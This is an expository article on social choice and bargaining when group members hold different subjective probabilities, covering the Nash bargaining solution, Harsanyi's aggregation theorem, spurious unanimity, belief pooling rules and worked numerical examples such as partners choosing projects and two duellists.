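# Bargaining over group decisions when people hold different subjective probabilities

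## The problem and the tools: beliefs, utilities and the Nash bargaining solution

Groups often have to choose one course of action while their members disagree about the facts. Business partners invest in a joint venture with different market forecasts, doctors on a panel choose a treatment while disagreeing about how well it works, and governments sign a climate treaty with different estimates of future damage. Economists, statisticians and philosophers study such decisions. In their models, an agent is a person, institution or machine that combines the views of the principals and makes the group decision for them. A principal can be a person, firm or state.

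Principals can differ in what they want and in how likely they think events are. Economists have had workable theories for differences in what people want since the 1950s. Differences in belief create a separate problem, because every principal may like an arrangement for reasons that cannot all be right.

### Two partners and the weather

Ann and Ben own a venture together and must commit to one project before they know whether it will rain. Project R pays each of them 10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, and Project D does the reverse. Project S pays each of them 6 in any weather. If they fail to agree, each gets 2. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and Ben thinks it is 0.2.

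R is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to Ann and 0.2 × 10 = 2 to Ben. D reverses the figures.

| Option | Each gets if it rains | Each gets if dry | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben | Product of gains over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 × 0 = 0 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 × 6 = 0 |
| S | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Coin toss between R and D | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 | 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
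| No agreement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ann and Ben always receive equal amounts, so they disagree only because their forecasts differ. If they agreed on the probability of rain, both would want R when it was above 0.6, D when it was below 0.4, and S in between.

### Acts, beliefs and utilities

R, D and S are acts: options that yield a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. The states here are rain and dry weather. Ann's probability of 0.8 is a subjective probability, or belief, meaning how likely she herself takes the event to be. Her subjective expected utility for an act is the average of her utilities over its outcomes, weighted by her own probabilities. For a principal *i* and an act *f* with *k* possible states,

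Uᵢ(f) = pᵢ(s₁) · uᵢ(f(s₁)) + … + pᵢ(sₖ) · uᵢ(f(sₖ)),

where pᵢ is the principal's belief about the states and uᵢ the principal's utility for outcomes.

Economists distinguish a roulette wheel, whose probabilities everybody knows, from a horse race, where each bettor must supply their own. For the horse race case, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms chooses as if maximising the average above, with a single set of probabilities determined by those preferences (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*). The axioms don't require two people to have the same probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, mention wars or financial crises in 2060 as events for which objective probabilities may not exist and on which reasonable people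 may differ.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The walker rates being dry but encumbered at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it 4. If the ratings become 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of her choices, so the claim that Ann's 10 equals Ben's 10 has no meaning in the theory.

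A prior is a principal's belief before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the belief after seeing it. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain, and is four times as likely to do so before a wet day as before a dry one. Ann's odds on rain rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. Ben's rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. They still disagree, even though they saw the same evidence and interpreted it the same way.

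### What the partners can reach, and what Nash would have them choose

Each outcome can be plotted as a point, with Ann's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, each calculated from that person's own prior. Failure to agree is at (2, 2), R at (8, 2), D at (2, 8) and S at (6, 6). Ann and Ben can also choose between options by tossing a coin. They disagree about the probability of rain but agree about the coin's, so a lottery between two options lies on the straight line between their points, at a position that depends on the odds. The feasible set consists of all the options and lotteries, which together fill a kite with the four points as its corners.

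The kite's two outer edges run from R to S and from S to D. Every point on them is ex ante Pareto efficient, meaning that no other option is better for one principal and no worse for the rest when each judges by their own prior. The coin toss between R and D, at (5, 5), lies inside the kite and is inefficient, since S is better for both Ann and Ben. Efficiency does not determine how they should share their gains. R, for example, is efficient but leaves Ben with no more than he would get by walking away.

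Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed an answer. He imagined two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each fully informed about the other's tastes. He measured their gains from the disagreement point, which is what each expects to get if they reach no agreement, here (2, 2). A reasonable solution, he argued, meets these conditions:

- If some feasible option would make both bargainers better off than *x*, then *x* is not the solution.
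- If the feasible set looks the same after the bargainers swap places, they gain equally.
- If the bargainers would settle on *x* from a large set of options, they also settle on *x* from any smaller set that still contains it.
- The choice of unit and zero point for either bargainer's utility makes no difference to the outcome.

Nash built the last condition into his set-up and listed the others as assumptions. Only one rule satisfies all of them. It selects the feasible pair of utilities that maximises

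(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the utilities at the disagreement point, and neither bargainer may end up below that point. With more principals the product has one factor for each. This rule is the Nash bargaining solution.

In the rain example, the Nash solution selects S. The only alternatives to check are lotteries along the outer edges. If Ann and Ben take R with probability *p* and S otherwise, their gains are 4 + 2p and 4 − 4p. The product is 16 − 8p − 8p², which is below 16 for any *p* above zero. The same holds for lotteries between S and D, with Ann's and Ben's gains exchanged.

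Because the kite is symmetric, efficiency and equal gains are enough to single out S. Nash's proof for asymmetric sets also uses the other two conditions. We can choose units so that the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large symmetric square with one side on the line where the two utilities add up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) from the square. The third condition implies that (1, 1) is also the choice from the original, smaller set.

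The solution gives equal gains only in the symmetric case. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money, and the solution is for Bill to trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of his own utility and Jack gains 5 of his, for a product of 60.

Unlike a plain sum of utilities, the product of gains ranks options the same way whatever units each person's utility is measured in. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 3 changes the sum from 12 to 24 for S and from 10 to 26 for D, so the sum now favours D. The product of gains triples for every option, so it still favours S. This is an advantage when the principals share no common scale of utility, but some critics consider it a defect. *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory* (Weerahandi and Zidek, 1981) reports the case of 100 chips that one person can cash for 1 dollar each and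 another for 99 dollars each. An intuitively natural division gives 99 chips to the first person and 1 to the second, so that both receive the same amount of money. The Nash solution splits the chips evenly, because the factors 1 and 99 do not affect which division has the largest product.

Nash's bargainers differed only in taste, and Weerahandi and Zidek extended his solution to people with different beliefs by using each person's own subjective expected utility in the product. They also included "no action" as an option, which lets every member veto decisions that would leave him or her worse off in expectation. Their version assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and utilities and that nobody bluffs or threatens. Nash (1953) added threats to the theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Other conditions yield other solutions, such as the one Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived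 in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*.

The product of gains can be calculated with priors or posteriors, and the two can favor different options. In ex ante bargaining, the principals agree on a binding rule for responding to evidence before it arrives. In interim bargaining, they bargain after they have seen the evidence and updated. After the forecaster's announcement, R is worth about 9.4 to Ann and 5 to Ben. The product of gains for R is then about 7.4 × 3 = 22, well above the 16 for S, so partners who bargain at that point choose R. Partners who had already bound themselves to S could not switch.

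### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, approached group choice without any bargaining or disagreement point. Suppose that all the principals accept the same probabilities and maximise expected utility, and that the group does so as well. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity: it is indifferent between two options when every principal is, and it prefers an option that at least one principal prefers and nobody opposes. Then the group's utility for any option *f*, in Mongin and Pivato's statement of the theorem, must have the form

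W(f) = a₁U₁(f) + … + aₙUₙ(f) + b,

with positive weights a₁ to aₙ that are the same for every option. In short, an efficient group that maximises expected utility maximises a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Suppose Ann and Ben agreed about the weather, and the utility pairs (8, 2) for R, (2, 8) for D and (6, 6) for S came from their tastes alone. If Ann's utility has weight *w* and Ben's has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sum is 2 + 6*w* for R, 8 − 6*w* for D, and 6 for S. The group chooses S when *w* is between one third and two thirds, R when *w* is higher, and D when it is lower.

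The theorem does not determine the weights *w*. Mongin and Pivato point out that the weights need not be equal and that they depend on the units in which the principals measure utility. This is one of several reasons the economist Amartya Sen and others resisted Harsanyi's view that the theorem supports utilitarianism.

The Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum on any given feasible set, with each principal's weight inversely proportional to their gain. In the rain example both gains are 4, so the weights are equal. But the bargain determines these weights, so they change with the feasible set and the disagreement point, whereas a group of Harsanyi's kind uses the same weights for every decision.

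The result requires shared beliefs. When all principals assign the same probability to a state, that probability factors out of their terms for that state, leaving a weighted sum of utilities that can serve as the group's own utility. When principals hold different beliefs, a group cannot in general both maximise expected utility and respect unanimity, as Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*.

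### Efficient by whose probabilities?

Before the facts are known, "efficient" has one natural meaning if people share beliefs but several if they don't, and an option can be efficient in one sense but not in another. Judging efficiency at different stages adds further meanings. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when one assesses people's welfare and whether one allows for their incentives.

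Ex ante Pareto efficiency uses each principal's own beliefs to evaluate options. By that standard, S is efficient among the options in the table, but not once Ann and Ben can bet. Suppose the payoffs are money, which both value in proportion to the amount. They choose S and agree that Ben will give Ann his 6 if it rains and Ann will give Ben her 6 if it stays dry. Each assigns probability 0.8 to winning the bet and so expects 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, which both prefer to a certain 6.

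Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, doubt that such a trade is an improvement. They argue that tastes cannot be wrong, but that when two beliefs are incompatible, at least one person may be mistaken. They accept a change as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs and there is some single belief under which all of them would prefer it. The bet fails the second condition. If Ann and Ben shared a probability *p* of rain, her side would be worth 12p and his 12(1 − p), which add up to 12, so both cannot exceed 6. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, consider a stricter test, in which everyone must gain according to each party's actual belief.

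One can also compare options state by state, without assigning probabilities to the states. An option is inefficient in this sense if another is at least as good for every principal in every state and better for some principal in some state. The coin toss between R and D is inefficient because S yields 6 in either weather, while the coin toss yields an average of 5. Neither R nor D makes S inefficient, because each yields less than S in one of the two states. Hindsight is a stricter test, since once the weather is known, both partners will always wish they had chosen R or D.

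The agent may know more than the principals. Suppose that Ann and Ben's agent has a good private forecast and puts rain at 0.95. By the agent's beliefs, R is worth 9.5 to each partner, 3.5 more than S. An agent can also come to know more just by hearing what each principal has learned. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people share a prior of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 over three states. One learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Option *g* pays both of them 100 in the first and third states and nothing in the second, while option *g′* pays both 100 in the second state only. After updating, each values *g* at 96 and *g′* at 4, so both prefer *g*. An agent who has heard both reports knows that the second state is true, so *g* pays nothing and *g′* pays 100.

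## Averaging beliefs and utilities separately: the two duellists

An agent can avoid bargaining by combining the principals' beliefs into one group belief and their utilities into one group utility, and choosing the option with the highest expected utility. The result can be the opposite of what every principal wants. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen, here called Carl and Dan, who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. Each man's utility is 1 if he wins, −5 if he loses and dies, and 0 if there is no duel.

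Suppose each duellist is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both want to fight. But their utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so an agent who maximises the sum expects −4 from the duel, whatever the group belief, and 0 from calling it off. If the disagreement point is no duel, the Nash bargaining solution instead selects the duel, because the product of gains is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for fighting and 0 for calling it off.

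Even with unequal weights, the group rejects the duel unless one man has more than eleven twelfths of the weight in both the average of utilities and the average of beliefs.

A man with these utilities wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If the two men shared a forecast, their chances would add up to 1, so at least one would not want to fight.

### Agreement for opposed reasons

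Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. People agree on an option for opposed reasons, because their differences in belief and taste cancel out. Dietrich gives a political case in which all the citizens of a state want to leave a larger union. Some want contact with the wider world and others want isolation, and each group thinks that independence will bring what it wants.

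Mongin criticizes the Pareto principle, which says that if every member of a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. He argues that an observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a preference alone is not a reason. For example, everyone may want a new bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. The observer must therefore look at why people hold their preferences, and if their reasons conflict, they have no common reason for the observer to adopt. The argument doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Carl and Dan can each defend his choice, and the only problem is that their reasons conflict.

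The argument concerns what is better for the group, not what its members have a right to decide. Mongin accepts that a unanimous vote can make a president legitimate even if some voters had strategic motives and preferred another candidate. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the two men's agreement to duel gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that society should prevent it. They also cite an earlier example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers option *a* to option *b*, but the panel's average utilities and average probabilities favour *b*. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

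### The impossibility theorem

If the Pareto principle holds without exceptions, averaging fails in far more cases than the duel. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that a group's belief depends only on its members' beliefs and its utility only on their utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. They proved that the group must then copy the beliefs of a single member.

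In 1995, Mongin proved a related theorem that does not assume separate aggregation. His paper *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* restates it for acts whose outcomes can be lotteries, which makes the proof short. Its example is an insurer who does not know how to elicit probabilities from a panel of experts and so asks them to rank possible insurance policies.

Two principals have beliefs p₁ and p₂ and utilities u₁ and u₂, and we assume that the group, like them, maximises expected utility. By the Pareto principle, the group is indifferent between two acts whenever both principals are, so its value W for an act depends only on the principals' expected utilities, U₁ and U₂. The group and each principal value a coin toss between two acts at the average of their values for those acts, so W must have the linear form in Harsanyi's theorem, a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + b.

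Now set everyone's utility for some outcome, such as "no duel", to 0, so that b disappears. Consider an act that yields outcome *x* in state *s* and "no duel" in every other state. Its value to the group is

T(s, x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x).

If the group has a single belief p₀ and a single utility u₀, this value must also equal p₀(s)u₀(x). For any such product, T(s, x) × T(t, y) = T(s, y) × T(t, x) for all states *s* and *t* and all outcomes *x* and *y*. Putting in the formula for T and cancelling leaves

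a₁a₂ × [p₁(s)p₂(t) − p₁(t)p₂(s)] × [u₁(x)u₂(y) − u₁(y)u₂(x)] = 0.

At least one of the factors must be zero, which leaves these possibilities:

- a₁ or a₂ is zero, and the group ignores one of the principals.
- The bracket with the beliefs is zero for every pair of states, and the principals have the same beliefs.
- The bracket with the utilities is zero for every pair of outcomes, and the principals have the same tastes or exactly opposite ones.

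For the duel, with a₁ = a₂ = 1, the values of T are as follows.

| State | Carl wins | Dan wins |
|---|---|---|
| Carl is the stronger | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 | 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4 |
| Dan is the stronger | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4 | 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 |

The duel yields a win for Carl in the top row and a win for Dan in the bottom row. The values of these outcomes add up to 0.8, so a group that follows the Pareto principle fights. But a win for Carl has a positive value in one state and a negative value in the other. Since probabilities are never negative, multiplying them by a single utility for "Carl wins" could not produce both values. However, the theorem requires the group to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including odd ones such as a win for Carl when Dan is the stronger.

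For larger groups, the result depends on how diverse the members are. If no member's utility is a weighted combination of the others', the group must adopt one member's beliefs. If no member's belief is a weighted combination of the others', the group must adopt one member's utilities, or in some versions their exact reverse. A stricter Pareto principle, under which the group must prefer an option that one member prefers and nobody opposes, rules out even dictatorship, because a dictatorial group is indifferent whenever the dictator is, even if another member has a preference.

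The group can satisfy the Pareto principle if its utility for an outcome may vary with the state, as the table above would require. Such variation can make sense, since money is worth more to a person who is alive to spend it. But the group's preferences then no longer determine its beliefs, because the figures in the table can be split into probabilities and utilities in infinitely many ways. Mongin concludes that this avoids the paradox by giving up the Bayesian theory. When he adds assumptions that make the probabilities determinate again, the impossibility returns for states where people's tastes differ enough.

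The same difficulty can also be used to object to the idea of spurious unanimity. We can infer Carl's beliefs from his choices only if we assume that his utilities do not vary with the state. Dietrich notes that some economists therefore reject the distinction between genuine and spurious agreement and keep the full Pareto principle.

### Groups that may withhold judgement

The theorem may require too much of the group. A group that is unsure of the probabilities could consider a whole set of them and call one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. It would then leave many pairs of options unranked. Danan and colleagues (2016) found that such a group can follow the Pareto principle and give every member some weight only if the members' own sets share at least one probability distribution.

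In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) relaxed the requirements further. In his model, each person attaches a penalty c(p) to every probability distribution *p*, with a penalty of zero for the most plausible ones. The person judges option *f* at least as good as option *g* if, for every *p*, the expected utility of *f* plus c(p) is no less than the expected utility of *g*. The group may be unable to compare some options, and its preferences may even be intransitive. Nakamura proved that if each member cares about some pair of outcomes to which all the others are indifferent, the group must still ignore somebody unless at least one distribution is most plausible to everyone. For example, if one member's best estimate of the chance of rain is 50 per cent and another's is 51 per cent, one of them gets no weight, even if both regard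 the neighbouring figures as almost equally plausible.

Even a shared set of probabilities doesn't prevent spurious unanimity. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) examined a mirror image of the Pareto principle, which says that if no member judges *f* at least as good as *g*, the group shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. The reform gives one of them 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the other the reverse. Both accept any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8. The reform is worth 10 to one politician at 0.8 and 10 to the other at 0.2, so neither judges the status quo at least as good as the reform, and by the mirror principle the group may not either. Yet the politicians' utilities from the reform add up to −40 in both states, as the duellists' add up to −4.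 Kurata and Nakamura proved that a group with sufficiently diverse tastes can follow this principle and count everyone's tastes only if all members have the same single probability distribution.

### Which agreements should count

Gilboa and colleagues keep expected utility for the group but restrict the Pareto principle to acts whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. Suppose Carl and Dan replace their pistols with a fair coin, and whoever loses the toss dies. Each now expects a utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, so both refuse. The restricted principle applies to this refusal because they agree about the odds, but not to their agreement to fight, where Carl gives himself a 90 per cent chance of winning and Dan gives him 10 per cent.

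With this restriction, a group can both maximise expected utility and take account of all its members. Its utility must be a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its belief a weighted sum of their beliefs. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition covers only cases in which beliefs agree. Suppose that every member gives an event a probability of one half, but the group gives it more, and that the group prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*. The first of two acts yields *x* if the event occurs and *y* otherwise, and the second does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the acts, whatever their tastes, but the group prefers the first act. This violates the condition, so the group must also give the event a probability of one half. If events can be divided finely enough, a similar argument links the group's probability for every event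 to the members' probabilities.

Gilboa and colleagues also had a political reason to welcome this result. They argue that if no rule could combine everyone's preferences, a ruling party might feel free to ignore minorities.

However, agreement about the odds can also be spurious. In the earlier example, two people share a prior over three states, then one rules out the first state and the other rules out the third. Both now give the middle state a probability of 0.04, so the restricted principle applies and the group must bet against that state. But their combined information proves that the middle state is true. Pivato and Tchouante consider this a serious weakness of the condition. Dietrich describes a similar problem, in which people hold the same belief for opposite reasons. Some people might think that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy because government advisers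 said so and are reliable, while others might think so because the advisers denied it and are usually wrong.

Pivato and Tchouante avoid the problem by choosing events on which people would agree almost regardless of what they know. One example is whether a late decimal digit of tomorrow's temperature is 7. Two people may hold different views about the temperature, but if their probabilities vary smoothly, both will give this event a probability close to 0.1. Their probabilities approach 0.1 as the digit chosen gets later, and learning more about the weather doesn't change that limit. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to acts that depend on sequences of events like these. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but its beliefs can be anything.

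Pivato and Tchouante use a separate condition for beliefs, which covers only acts whose two possible outcomes everyone ranks in the same way. If everyone maximises expected utility, this condition makes the group's belief a weighted average of the members' beliefs but does not determine the group's utility. They want to keep the two questions separate because combining utilities is an ethical problem, while combining beliefs is a problem about evidence, and they see no reason why one theorem should settle both.

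For people with sets of probabilities, Danan and colleagues had already restricted the principle to acts over which tastes do not conflict. Under that condition, every distribution in the group's set must be an average of distributions that its members accept. Kurata and Nakamura add a matching version of their mirror principle, which prevents the group from discarding too many probabilities. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so that it beats the status quo only if state A is more than 70 per cent likely. One politician accepts probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and the other from 0.2 to 0.3. Danan and colleagues' condition would allow the group to settle on 0.8 alone and approve the reform, although neither politician judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. Under the added condition, the group's set must include some probability between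 0.3 and 0.6, which blocks the reform.

### Brandl's rule

Most of these theorems leave the weights open, which can matter a great deal. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) points out that when a group has at least as many members as there are outcomes, almost any group utility can be written as a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His rule has no free weights. It takes the plain average of the members' beliefs, rescales each member's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, and adds the rescaled utilities. Members who are indifferent between all acts do not count.

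Rescaling gives Carl and Dan each a utility of 0 for death, 5/6 for no duel and 1 for victory. Their utilities then add up to 1 if they duel, whoever wins, and to about 1.67 if they don't, so the group chooses no duel. Brandl's own example has two states and three outcomes. Act *f* yields outcome *a* in the first state and *b* in the second, and act *g* yields *c* in both.

| | Probability of first state | Utility of *a*, *b*, *c* | Expected utility of *f* | Expected utility of *g* |
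|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 1, 0, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Going by their own beliefs, neither member prefers *g*, and Member 2 prefers *f*. But if they shared any probability for the first state between 0.2 and 0.9, both would prefer *g*. Brandl's rule selects *g*, which has a total utility of 1.7, over *f*, which has a total of 1 in either state. The economist Yves Sprumont has axiomatised a rule that also rescales utilities but computes each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs. This rule selects *f*, by 1.8 to 1.7. It respects the full Pareto principle, but a group that uses it does not generally have a single belief and a single utility.

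Brandl derives his rule from six axioms, for groups of at least three members and at least four outcomes. The most important one applies when a group is indifferent between two acts and one member has no preferences at all. If that member comes to prefer one of the acts, the group should too, provided that the member's new belief and the group's old belief give each act's outcomes the same probabilities. Another axiom requires that changes in people's preferences over redundant acts not affect the group's ranking of the other acts. An act is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and some other act that remains available. The remaining axioms require that all members count equally, that nobody can impose a belief on the group, that small changes in preferences have small effects, and that the group is indifferent between all acts if every member is.

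Rescaling also has a drawback. In a version of the duel by Dietrich, Dan does not mind dying, so his utility is 0 if he loses or if there is no duel, and 1 if he wins. If these are the only outcomes, Brandl's rule gives the duel a total of 1 and no duel a total of 5/6, so the group chooses the duel whatever its beliefs. Carl's fear of death counts for no more than Dan's wish to win, because rescaling gives both men's utilities the same range.

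### Linear and geometric pools

A linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and Brandl's rule uses one with equal weights. A geometric pool raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies these together, and rescales the results across states to add up to 1. Ann puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.2. With equal weights, the linear pool gives rain a probability of 0.5. The geometric pool also gives 0.5, because rain and dry weather both start at √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 before rescaling.

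The pools differ once the forecaster predicts rain, which is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool of their beliefs | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Geometric pool of their beliefs | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Bayes' rule applied to a group prior of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The geometric pool gives the same result whether the agent pools first or updates first. The pooled odds are the product of Ann's and Ben's odds, each raised to a weight. Evidence with likelihood ratio L multiplies both people's odds by L, and because the weights add up to 1, it multiplies the pooled odds by L as well. The linear pool lacks this property when the weights are fixed, and an outsider can profit from the difference. Before the forecast, an agent using the linear pool would pay 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains,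 with the sale void unless the forecaster predicts rain. After such a prediction, the same agent would sell the ticket for 0.72, losing 0.08 whether or not it rains.

Dietrich shows the same inconsistency in his version of the duel, where Dan may also have a superior weapon. Carl assigns probability 0.85 to Carl being stronger, 0.05 to Dan being stronger and 0.10 to Dan having the better weapon. Dan assigns 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70 to the same events. An agent who uses average utilities and either the linear or the geometric pool would at first call off the duel. Then both men learn that Dan has no special weapon. An agent who updates the linear pool by Bayes' rule now values the duel at about 0.08 and approves it, while one who averages the men's new beliefs values it at −0.19 and forbids it. With the geometric pool, the value is about 0.01 whether the agent pools the beliefs before or after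 updating.

Changing the weights when evidence arrives can make linear pooling consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the forecaster predicts rain before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Ann would have given a forecast of rain a probability of 0.68 in advance, and Ben would have given it 0.32. If the agent uses these figures as the new weights, the average of their posteriors is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80, as Bayes' rule requires. Ann gains influence because she predicted the evidence better. But the agent has to remember those earlier probabilities. Dietrich notes that no rule that sets the weights from the members' current preferences alone can make linear pooling consistent with Bayes' rule, unless it gives one person's beliefs all the weight.

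Dietrich proved that, with at least three states, only one family of rules lets a group maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, respond continuously to its members' preferences, and respect their shared indifference when all their beliefs agree. These rules combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. He conjectures that a group cannot also satisfy Gilboa and colleagues' stronger condition unless it adopts one member's beliefs.

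The geometric pool also makes better use of what only one member knows, at least when that member has ruled something out. In the case with three states, the linear pool gives the middle state a probability of only 0.04, while the geometric pool gives it 1 because each person rules out a different one of the other two states. Evidence that doesn't rule out a state has less effect when only one member has it. If only Ann hears the forecast, the pooled odds on rain rise from 1:1 to 2:1, whereas they would rise to 4:1 if both heard it. If a member rules out a state by mistake, the geometric pool also gives that state a probability of zero.

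Another drawback is that the geometric pool depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the agent splits dry weather into cloudy and sunny. Ann gives these 0.19 and 0.01, and Ben gives them 0.01 and 0.79. Neither has changed their mind about rain, but its probability in the geometric pool rises from 0.50 to 0.75 because Ann and Ben disagree so strongly about the kinds of dry weather. In the linear pool it stays at 0.50. Dietrich replies that the linear pool's advantage is smaller in practice than it looks, because people who become aware of finer possibilities often revise their old probabilities too, which changes the linear pool as well.

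## Two statisticians who must report one estimate

A pooled belief can lead to a decision that nobody in the group supports. Suppose one statistician is confident that an unknown quantity is close to 0, and another is confident that it is close to 100. With equal weights, the geometric pool puts it close to 50, which both consider almost impossible. Weerahandi and Zidek used this example to show why a group with widely separated opinions may do better to compromise on the decision than to pool its members' beliefs.

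In Weerahandi and Zidek's version of the Nash solution, "no action" is the disagreement point. Suppose that it leaves member *i* with a utility of cᵢ, and that the same member expects Uᵢ(δ) from a decision rule δ, which may include a coin toss. A group of *n* members then chooses the rule that maximises

(U₁(δ) − c₁)^α₁ × … × (Uₙ(δ) − cₙ)^αₙ.

In the symmetric case, every exponent αᵢ is 1/n, and the group makes the same choice as it would with the plain product of gains.

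The economist Michael Bacharach distinguished a dialogue, in which people state their opinions and preferences openly, from bargaining, in which they misrepresent them for advantage. Weerahandi and Zidek took their method from bargaining theory, but it assumes an open dialogue and is meant for people who still disagree after talking honestly.

Coin tosses matter more here than in ordinary decision theory, where one person chooses. A lottery is worth the average of its options, so that person can always do at least as well by taking the best one. But two people with different favourites may both prefer a coin toss between those favourites to any option in the middle.

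### Meeting halfway or tossing a coin

Two statisticians, Eva and Finn, must report one estimate of an unknown mean. Eva's belief about the mean is a normal distribution centred at 0, and Finn's is one centred at 3, both with variance 1. Each gains 1 if the estimate is within a tiny margin of the true mean, and 0 if it isn't or if they report nothing. Each person's expected gain from an estimate is then proportional to the height of their bell curve at that point. If both curves are rescaled to peak at 1, an estimate *a* is worth exp(−a²/2) to Eva and exp(−(a − 3)²/2) to Finn.

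| Report | Worth to Eva | Worth to Finn | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| Coin toss between 0 and 3 | 0.5056 | 0.5056 | 0.2556 |
| Coin toss between 0.04 and 2.96 | 0.5059 | 0.5059 | 0.2559 |

The midpoint does badly because both curves are already low there. The best option is the coin toss between 0.04 and 2.96.

This follows from the shape of the sum of the two curves, which has a single hump at the midpoint if the centres are close together and two humps with a dip between them if they are far apart. Eva and Finn's total cannot exceed the height of the highest hump, and for a given total the product is largest when they share it equally. Reporting the midpoint gives them the maximum total, equally shared, when there is one hump, as does a fair coin toss between the two peaks when there are two.

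Let *d* be the distance between the centres and *x* the distance of each hump from the midpoint. A coin toss between the humps is worth

½ exp(−(d/2 − x)²/2) + ½ exp(−(d/2 + x)²/2) = exp(−d²/8 − x²/2) × cosh(xd/2)

to each person. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

x = (d/2) tanh(xd/2).

The midpoint, *x* = 0, is always a solution. The right-hand side starts with a slope of *d*²/4 and then flattens out, so there is another solution only if *d*²/4 > 1, that is, if *d* > 2. Statisticians whose centres are at most 2 apart therefore report the midpoint, and those further apart toss a coin. For *d* = 3, *x* is about 1.46, which gives the points 0.04 and 2.96.

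These points lie slightly inside the centres because Eva's curve is almost flat at its top. Moving her point from 0 to 0.04 makes her only very slightly worse off, and it helps Finn by slightly more. Just beyond the threshold, at d = 2.2, the points are much closer together, at 0.36 and 1.84.

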